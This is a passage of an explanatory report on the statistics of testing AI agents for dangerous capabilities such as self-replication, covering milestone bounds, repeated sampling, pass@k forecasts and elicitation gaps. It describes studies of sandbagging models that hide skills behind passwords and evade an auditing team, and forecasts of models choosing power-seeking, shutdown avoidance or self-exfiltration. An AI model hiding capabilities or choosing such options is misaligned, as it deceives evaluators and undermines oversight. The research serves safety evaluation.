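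Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their analysis to the Gemini record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If each failure returns the agent to the start, it could make 169 attempts by the formula above, or 185 by a computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk. If the agent keeps its progress, it could make 10.

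The figure of 169 can be checked by assuming the same success rate at every milestone. At a rate of 8.8%, the chance of forty failures in a row is 2.5%, so 8.8% is the highest rate compatible with the record. The chance of an unbroken pass through the task is that rate raised to the fourth power, or about one in 16,600. With 166 possible starting points, the total chance is just under 1%. Finishing from the last starting point takes at least three more attempts, which brings the number to 169.

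The same forty failures give a limit of one in 16,600 by this method and one in 2,700 by the older method of Phuong and colleagues. The older method is Bayesian and assumes beforehand that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely at each milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare the two limits because they are different kinds of statement.

Ten attempts is very few, because an agent needs four just to finish and so can fail only six times before it goes beyond what the tests covered. It could fail that often in a single long run, during which it normally keeps the files and access it has gained. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 answers in one run on their benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

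More testing helps far less if the agent keeps its progress. For the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate these limits:

| Failed runs at each of four milestones | Attempts covered if a failure returns the agent to the start | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

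In the right-hand column, the evaluators can vouch for roughly as many attempts as they made at each milestone. To cover a million attempts at a completion risk of one in 10,000, they would need about 1,200 failed test runs if the agent always returns to the start and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Neither figure includes the work of building the prepared states.

Many tasks have checkpoints, so an agent that fails keeps some of its progress. For example, if a task has four milestones and one checkpoint in the middle, the agent repeats at most two milestones after a failure. When the risk is small, covering 16 times as many attempts then takes about four times as many tests. It would take twice the original number of tests without any checkpoint and 16 times the original number with a checkpoint after every milestone.

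Checkpoints also affect how evaluators should divide their test runs. Suppose an agent must pass three milestones in a row, then reaches a checkpoint and has one milestone left. Given enough attempts, it is almost certain to pass that last milestone, so more failed test runs there do little to lower the bound. The efficient plan is to divide nearly all the test runs equally among the first three milestones.

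These results are proved mathematically, so they hold whenever their assumptions do. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that they can't check the main assumptions with their test data, and that the certified number of attempts can change substantially if one of those assumptions is wrong.

### Other routes to the goal

The milestone method assumes that the agent can reach the goal only by passing the chosen milestones in order. Højmark and colleagues, some of them at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tested the method on ten small tasks using two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks involved programming, logic and arithmetic, and many came from the GAIA benchmark.

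They ran the agent 100 times on each full task and 100 times on each of its milestones. Runs on a later milestone began from the saved transcript of a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone. They could then compare the product of the milestone success rates with the measured success rate on the full task.

They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. The milestone method did well here, and the measured rate lay outside its 97.5% interval on only one task of the ten. Under the other grading, only the final answer counted. The milestone estimate was now too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the measured rate was above the top of the interval. The table gives five of the tasks:

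| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Measured rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Work out quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 97% | 96% |

The first row matters most for null results because success was rare there. The measured rate was ten times the upper limit. That rate comes from only three successes in 100 runs, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.6%, is twice the limit.

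Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should suit the method. They expect larger errors on realistic work, where an agent can do steps in a different order or find an unplanned approach. But all ten tasks were much easier than replication, and on most of them the agent succeeded in at least a quarter of its runs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the error than for its size on a task where success is very rare.

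An agent could replicate itself in many ways. An evaluator might define the milestones as exploiting a flaw in a web server, stealing a password and copying the weights across. But an agent could skip the first by finding a password in a public file, and if the model is openly available, it could download the weights instead of copying them. The evaluator could not tell from failures at the chosen milestones whether the agent would succeed by either route.

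Broader milestones reduce this problem. Every route to a working replica on another machine includes the milestone "the agent can run programs on a second machine", but only some routes use a particular software flaw. The drawback is that evaluators then have to prepare a starting state for each way an agent could have reached the milestone.

### Prepared states and real ones

The bounds on a campaign require that an agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test. A prepared state may be easier than one the agent reaches on its own, because a tidy transcript written by an evaluator contains none of the agent's own errors. That would make the bound cautious. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long but simple tasks, found that models make more errors when the text they are working from contains their own earlier errors. Performance improved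 when the model could see only its most recent turns, but telling it to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

That advantage may not exist for current models. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when models in the same study could reason at length before answering.

Starting from a prepared state can also make the task harder. An agent that broke into a machine itself knows how it did so and what it found on the way. An agent that evaluators place at the copying stage with a short description may fail because it lacks one of those details. The real success rate would then be higher than the tested one, and the bound would be too low. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by starting each milestone from the agent's own successful transcripts, but that works only if some runs pass the earlier milestones, and none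 did in the Gemini record.

Learning during a campaign can also break the assumption. The bound still holds if an agent remembers its failures and adapts, as long as its chance of success on the next attempt never rises above the tested rate. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its command will often exceed that rate. The tested rate has to include such corrections, so each test run should be long enough for the agent to make them.

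### One cause behind several successes

Multiplying success rates also misleads if one hidden factor decides the outcome at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-milestone example in which a single draw at the start of a campaign decides whether all its attempts succeed or all fail. If the chance of a favourable draw is 1%, tests from prepared states show a 1% success rate at each milestone. The product of the two rates is 1 in 10,000, but the agent completes the task in 1 campaign out of 100.

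Suppose a model refuses in 95% of campaigns and passes all four milestones in the rest. Forty separate test runs, ten at each milestone, would all fail about 13% of the time. When they did, Phuong and colleagues' method would again give a bound below one in 2,700, even though the model succeeds in one campaign out of 20. A prompt that happens to unlock a skill, or a flaw in the test network that makes every later step easy, would have the same effect.

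Evaluators who can't rule out a common cause can't multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo on software made of several components, which shows that if the outcomes may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts is no better than testing the whole. The forty Gemini failures would then support an upper bound of about 9% on the chance of success in one trial. That is roughly the bound that forty failed complete runs would give, and about 250 times the published figure.

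A positive control can show how far to trust the multiplied milestone rates. Evaluators can take a model that sometimes completes the whole chain and test it on both the full chain and each milestone separately, as Højmark and colleagues did on their small tasks. They can then compare the product of its milestone rates with its measured success rate on the full chain. If the measured rate is much higher, the agent is finding other routes, the prepared states are too hard, or its successes share a cause. A close match is less conclusive, because a new model may take a route that the control never found.

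## Experiments that sample more and count the failures that appear

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal on the first try may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured these small chances and used them to predict the model's behaviour over many more prompts than they had tested. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question.

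If testers take one response per prompt, they will probably record a failure both for a prompt that works one time in 20 and for one that works one time in a billion. The first prompt's much higher elicitation probability shows how close the test came to a success.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

As people try more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise. To forecast how fast, Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score,

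ψ = −log(−log p).

With natural logarithms, a *p* of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, one in 1,000 gives −1.9, and one in two gives 0.4. The researchers then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, that share is one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth. Extending a straight line through the ten points to a share of one in 100,000 gives the highest score to expect among 100,000 prompts.

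The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for choosing this type but no proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

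Suppose that the best of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) and the tenth-best has 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). If the straight-line trend holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent. The best of 10,000 prompts should then have an elicitation probability of about 3%, and the best of 100,000 about 18%, even though sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly produce no failures.

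In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous information, ten about chemicals and nine about biological agents. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of both that had not yet had safety training. They measured elicitation probability by calculating how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and works even when the probability is far too small to measure by sampling answers.

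The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
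|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Forecasts to 10,000 queries were more accurate when the test was larger, with an average error of 2.2 for 100 test queries and 1.3 for 1,000.

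The forecasts can also guide a search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a cheap model or an expensive one should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per query, and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. But when fewer than ten queries had produced the keyword, they had to sample 500 answers per query, because the score is undefined for a query that never produces it. This is a serious obstacle for replication tests, because if every run fails, testers have no scores to fit a line to. They also can't calculate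 the probability of a particular sentence instead, because no single sentence amounts to breaking into a machine.

### Forecasting misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on choices related to loss of control. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up an assistant for a purpose such as sales or medicine. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of them misaligned. Forty-one questions were about power-seeking, 33 about avoiding shutdown, and 33 about self-exfiltration, in which the model moves its weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

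Across all three types, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller in the harder cases, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half. The forecast was off by 0.14 in those cases, and the baseline by 0.18. When the team averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

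These results measure only propensity, based on answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers might not match a model's behaviour on open-ended tasks. A model can also choose the option to copy its weights without having the skill to do it.

All the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts against attackers who adapt to the model, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test.

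### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put each of 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times. They used the plain requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. For comparison, they also took one answer per request with the randomness switched off. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

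| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples per request, even rare grading errors matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues used a model as the grader and acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that their grader wrongly flagged far fewer than one in 10,000 harmless answers, at least for that model.

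Because so much sampling takes a lot of compute, they also developed an estimate that needs less, based on *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. To alter the model, they compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove that direction as the model runs, which makes it refuse less. They keep the sampling close to the original model's by blending the two models or by using the altered one only for the first part of each answer.

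If *k* is the number of answers sampled from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of producing that exact answer, and q(xᵢ) is the altered model's. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, the altered model gives one once in ten, and the ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the same for every harmful answer. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 answers are harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is about 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. A tester who took 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

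The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates. That comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answers, so it does not test the accuracy of the smallest estimates. The method could also miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model almost never gives, even if the original sometimes does.

Angell and colleagues used this more efficient estimate to measure how much a request's wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. Grok-3 wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, none designed to trick the models being tested. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester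 would need about 600 billion samples of the original wording, compared with about 2,000 of the rewording.

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences. Direct sampling still confirmed the general pattern, because the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Trying a few other wordings can therefore be a better use of samples than repeating one prompt thousands of times.

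Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. They divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. This makes the task easier than predicting how a model will respond to new requests.

### Why averages settle before rare failures appear

How many samples per prompt are enough depends on what testers want to know. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small models 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. They sampled each prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate run:

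| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that failed, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Answers that failed, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 samples | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150-sample run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

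The average failure rate hardly changed, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. If prompts with lower failure rates are common, many of them must remain undiscovered even after 150 samples. A prompt that fails once in 100 answers has a 22% chance of showing no failures in 150 samples, and one that fails once in 1,000 has an 86% chance.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), an earlier paper by one of the two authors, seems to show less benefit from extra sampling. Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts, with up to 100 samples per prompt. Estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and further sampling reduced the uncertainty only slightly. Broadwater suggests that testers could stop once the estimates reach the precision they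 want.

Both findings can hold because prompts that rarely fail add little to the average failure rate but can add many to the count of failing prompts. Suppose that of 100 prompts, five fail every time, 20 fail once in 1,000 answers, and 75 never fail. The average failure rate is 5.02%, and even a few answers per prompt will give an estimate close to 5%. The 20 prompts that rarely fail contribute only 0.02 percentage points, too little to detect from the average. A tester can expect to have found only one of them after 50 answers per prompt, and about 13 after 1,000.

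Broadwater's own results fit this explanation. For all four models, fewer prompts were free of failures under repeated sampling than with three samples each. A settled average is a good reason to stop sampling when testers want to know how often a model fails in ordinary use, but not when they are looking for self-replication, where one working prompt is enough.

Some of the 790 newly found failures may be grading errors. Broadwater and Broadwater compared the automatic grader with a person on 200 answers, and the person agreed with 81% of the failures the grader flagged. When testers count a prompt as failing after one bad answer in 150, a single grading mistake can misclassify the prompt.

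Testers can take more samples from the clean prompts that seem most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the first five answers to each prompt to predict, from the text, which other prompts were likely to fail. The 10% of clean prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the failures found later for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, so most of the failures lay outside that 10%. Ranking Qwen's prompts by how closely they resembled prompts that had already failed worked almost as well. Both methods need some known failures, so they can't help when no prompt has produced one.

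### Predicting success over many attempts

Related research forecasts pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, from far fewer than *k* attempts per task. A common method plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of *k* and extends a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can predict success rates above 100%. The method treats the estimates for different values of *k* as independent, although they come from the same samples. It also assumes a straight-line relationship that may hold only at large *k*.

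Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta-binomial model, with a separate success rate for each task, to the number of successes. They also direct more attempts to the hardest tasks, because tasks with very low success rates determine the results at large *k*. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods when checked against records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and harmful requests.

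The statistical model forecasts poorly both when some attempts succeed and when none do. If some succeed, it gives every task some chance of success, so its predicted pass@k approaches 100% as *k* grows, even for tasks that the AI cannot do. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks with up to 100 attempts per request, had to add a separate group of requests that never succeed. The fit was still poor because some requests worked on almost every attempt and many others only rarely. If no attempt at any task succeeds, the best fit gives every task a success rate of zero and predicts no successes at any *k*, whether the test had ten runs or 10,000. The rule for directing attempts to hard tasks does not help either, because it spreads attempts evenly when none have succeeded.

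Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a more general limit. If testers make *n* attempts at each task, the results determine pass@k only up to k = n, apart from some special cases. Two populations of tasks can produce the same pattern of successes in *n* attempts and still have different pass@k values when k is greater than *n*. Testing more tasks gives a more precise estimate of the pattern but does not remove this ambiguity. Any forecast beyond *n* attempts therefore depends on an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks.

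They measured this ambiguity on public records of 10,000 attempts per problem, in four combinations of model and benchmark. With 16 attempts per problem, the estimated chance that a model would still have failed after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty fell to about 3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Under one way of treating the data, the beta-binomial forecast understated the remaining failures on another mathematics benchmark by a factor of at least 85. For a dangerous capability, that error is cautious because it overstates what the model can do. In the other three cases, the forecast understated what the model can do, though by much less.

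Later methods also depend on an assumed pattern. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts the success of repeated attacks from the same small number of attempts at each request. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies the beta-binomial approach to reasoning under token limits.

Singh and Singh also give a limit that holds however success rates vary, provided that the tasks are a random sample and attempts at each task are independent. Their formula can be applied to prompts when every run fails. At 95% confidence, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a new prompt is then at most

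1 − 0.05^(k/N),

where *N* is the total number of runs in the test and *k* is no smaller than the number of runs per prompt. Take 20 prompts with ten runs each, all failures. The limit is 14% for ten attempts at a new prompt and 78% for 100 attempts. For 1,000 attempts it is nearly 100%, which says nothing useful. Two hundred failed runs therefore offer little reassurance about an agent that can try a single prompt hundreds of times.

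### From text answers to agent runs

The plainest obstacle to sampling this deeply in a replication test is the number of tokens needed. Broadwater counts about 1,800 tokens for each text answer, including the grading. At that rate, the 3.13 million answers that Angell and colleagues drew from each model would use about 5.6 billion tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 100 million tokens for one agent run on AISI's simulated company network, enough for about 55,000 graded answers. The 5.6 billion tokens would therefore cover only 56 full-length agent runs, and if all 56 failed, the upper bound on the agent's success rate would still be 5.2%.

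Most of the sampling experiments also measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, which is different from its ability to replicate. A model that answers after hundreds of refusals often had the information all along, whereas an agent can fail a replication test because it cannot exploit a flaw or start the copied model. Kazdan and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems, which are a closer comparison because solving them requires skill. Even with these problems, they could not measure success rates below one in 10,000.

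This difference limits importance sampling as well. Making a model less inclined to refuse does not teach it to break into a computer, so the altered model may produce no more successes than the original. Testers would need a version of the model that succeeds more often and gives a reasonable probability to the same actions. They would also need access to the weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the formula to several turns by multiplying the probability ratios for each turn. Over hundreds of turns, small differences between the two models can multiply into enormous ones, so a few runs may determine the estimate.

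The pass@k forecasts also assume that each attempt starts fresh. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model reflects on its errors or repairs code after seeing it fail, but an agent attempting to replicate does both.

The prompts and models also limit how far these results apply. Each experiment used prompts from a benchmark or prompts that a model wrote from a fixed recipe, and most of the models tested were small. The Claude models in the forecasting experiments were larger, but Anthropic has since replaced them. None of the results gives a number of samples that evaluators could apply directly to a current agent.

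Taking many samples is more practical for short milestones, such as writing the command that starts a copied model. Testers can repeat such a step thousands of times for the cost of one long run, and the model may succeed often enough for them to measure the rate. The limits of testing milestones separately still apply.

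## Experiments on how much capability a limited search misses

Testers learn little from sampling thousands of a model's answers if none of their prompts elicits the skill. To measure how often a search misses a skill, they need a positive control, which is a model known to have that skill. Several teams have made one by training a model to hide something it can do.

### Skills hidden behind a password

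In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The password doesn't help solve the problem, so the difference between a model's scores with and without it shows how much skill is hidden.

The researchers then tried to recover the skill without using the password. Their main method was *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They worked with open models of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on four main tasks:

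| Task | Problems in the data set | Correct demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one, for most of the hidden skill |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one, for most of the hidden skill |
| Explaining the error in faulty code | 3,726 | A few gave most of the gain, but no number recovered the full skill |
| Multiple-choice questions (the MMLU benchmark) | 15,439 | A few hundred |

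Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more examples because a one-letter answer contains less information than a page of reasoning and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their full skill, however many examples they saw. This weakens some real safety tests, such as Anthropic's 2024 search for dangerous skills in Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

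For a new dangerous capability, evaluators may have no correct demonstrations. If they can recognise success, they can still train the model by rewarding it, a form of *reinforcement learning*. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden skill in writing and criticising code, but only when the model's ordinary answers were already good enough. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely found a correct solution, so there were few correct answers to reward.

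A replication test in which no run succeeds has the same problem, because there is nothing to reward. Evaluators could reward individual milestones instead, but fifty rounds of 640 attempts would still take 32,000 agent runs, or 3.2 trillion tokens at 100 million tokens per run.

These locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides a skill for some other reason. In a small experiment with toy models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models locked from the start of training as to unlock models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. They also made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, so their results don't show how well prompting works.

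### A contest between hiders and searchers

Hofstätter and colleagues also studied whether evaluators can recover hidden skills from password-locked models, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) focused more on the harder question of whether evaluators can tell which models are sandbagging, or hiding capabilities. Their team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, organised a contest. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to find the sandbagging ones without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them.

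Two of the five models were sandbagging. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which the red team had trained to imitate a Llama model with eight billion. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was the indentation of its tool descriptions. The red team had also given two of the other three models odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, to mislead the searchers.

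In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Prompting caused most of these errors. The blue team gave the models worked examples and tried sixteen other system prompts, looking for unexpected jumps in performance. Cedar improved less than some honest models, and even irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised an honest model's score. There were also so many combinations of prompt, model and task that the team struggled to repeat each one often enough to be sure of the result.

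In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each task it took one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem and trained the suspect on it repeatedly. The table combines what the team saw during the contest with checks that the researchers made afterwards:

| Method | Cedar, underperforming on many tasks | Oak, underperforming only on hacking |
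|---|---|---|
| Worked examples and varied prompts | Smaller gains than some honest models | 8 points on hacking |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain |
| One demonstration of a different task | Large gains on most tasks | Ineffective |
| One demonstration of the same task | Full performance or better | About 35 points on hacking |

For Cedar, one training example was more effective than the whole set of prompts. The blue team's belief that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team had judged only Oak correctly in the first phase, but its belief that Oak was sandbagging then fell from 93% to 49%. The team ran out of time before fine-tuning any model on the hacking challenges, where one demonstration would probably have exposed Oak. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

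Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Oak gained about 35 points from training on a single demonstration but only 13 from being given its password, so the larger gain overstates how much it had been sandbagging. One model that was not sandbagging gained ten points on a science test. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training on one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. A jump after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. When evaluators only want to know how much a model could do, a false alarm of this kind is less harmful than missing a capability.

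The contest had one blue team and ten models, including five simpler ones from a practice round, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate. In the practice round, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other after trying prompts, and wrongly accused no honest model. Those sandbaggers had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and their mistakes looked less natural than Cedar's. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal.

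### Better tools for models that hide nothing

An ordinary model can also score well below its potential if testers give it no tools or a poor scaffold. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed improvements of this kind and measured each by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If adding a web browser raises a score as much as training with five times the compute, the browser has a gain of five.

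The review covered tool use, prompting methods, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the improvements had a gain of more than five, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a range of five to 20, which leaves out the earlier review's gains above 20.

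By this measure, an evaluator who leaves out a useful tool may in effect be testing a model trained with a fifth of the compute. However, the estimate dates from 2023 and comes from published benchmark results rather than new experiments. Developers now train many models to use tools and reason at length, so the model that evaluators receive may already include some of the gain. Davidson and colleagues also found that different improvements help with different tasks, so evaluators can infer little about replication from an average gain.

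Refusals can hide as much capability as a missing tool can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports a test of 60 questions on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. The 90% figure is a cautious upper limit, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong.

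OpenAI could replace that assumption with a measurement on three biological design tests, because it also had a version of Astra that doesn't refuse. That version did slightly better than the ordinary model on two tests and slightly worse on the third, and stayed below the warning level on all three. Removing refusals therefore doesn't always uncover a hidden skill. OpenAI describes all its capability results as lower bounds, which other prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might exceed.

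### Longer runs

In cybersecurity tests, AISI and the security company Irregular varied how long an agent could work, AISI by changing the token limit and Irregular by changing the turn limit. Both old and new models solved substantially more tasks with higher limits, and the newer models kept improving at limits where the older ones had begun to level off. An evaluator who keeps last year's limit may therefore underestimate this year's model by more than they underestimated last year's.

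The effect extends beyond hacking to software engineering. When AISI later raised the budget from one million tokens to ten million, performance on two sets of software tasks rose by about 25%. On one of them, TerminalBench, scores were still improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically use. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the Institute's study covered seven benchmarks.

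AISI also found that the compute an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do the same task. This was true even of the successful run that used the least compute on each task, which suggests that long tasks require a minimum amount of compute, even in a lucky run. If so, a token limit can make success on a long task impossible, not just less likely.

If a task needs at least 20 million tokens, an evaluator who divides a budget of one billion tokens into a hundred runs of ten million each will see every run fail. The evaluator could use the rule of three to report a success rate below 3%, which would be correct for runs of that length. If the model succeeds in 30% of runs that are long enough, ten runs of 100 million tokens would use the same number of tokens in total and have a 97% chance of at least one success.

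OpenAI's system card describes a test in which the company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser, up to 64 helper agents and the goal of breaking in through unreported flaws. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the released version's protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the released version. With a 24-hour limit, the experts would have recorded a failure, and repeating the test with the same limit might well have produced several more.

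Even tests with very large token budgets may not find the limit of a model's ability. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks in April 2026, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further improvement with more. But the simulated networks lack some of the defences of real ones, so a larger budget would raise the measured performance, while a more realistic target would lower it.

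A tight limit doesn't always hide a skill. AISI uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens for a set of narrower hacking tasks, the longest of which would take a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. Testers can check whether the success rate, or the number of milestones passed, is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, longer runs are a better use of tokens than another hundred prompts. If the agent gives up early or repeats the same mistake, it needs a different tool, scaffold or prompt.

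### Models that recognise a test

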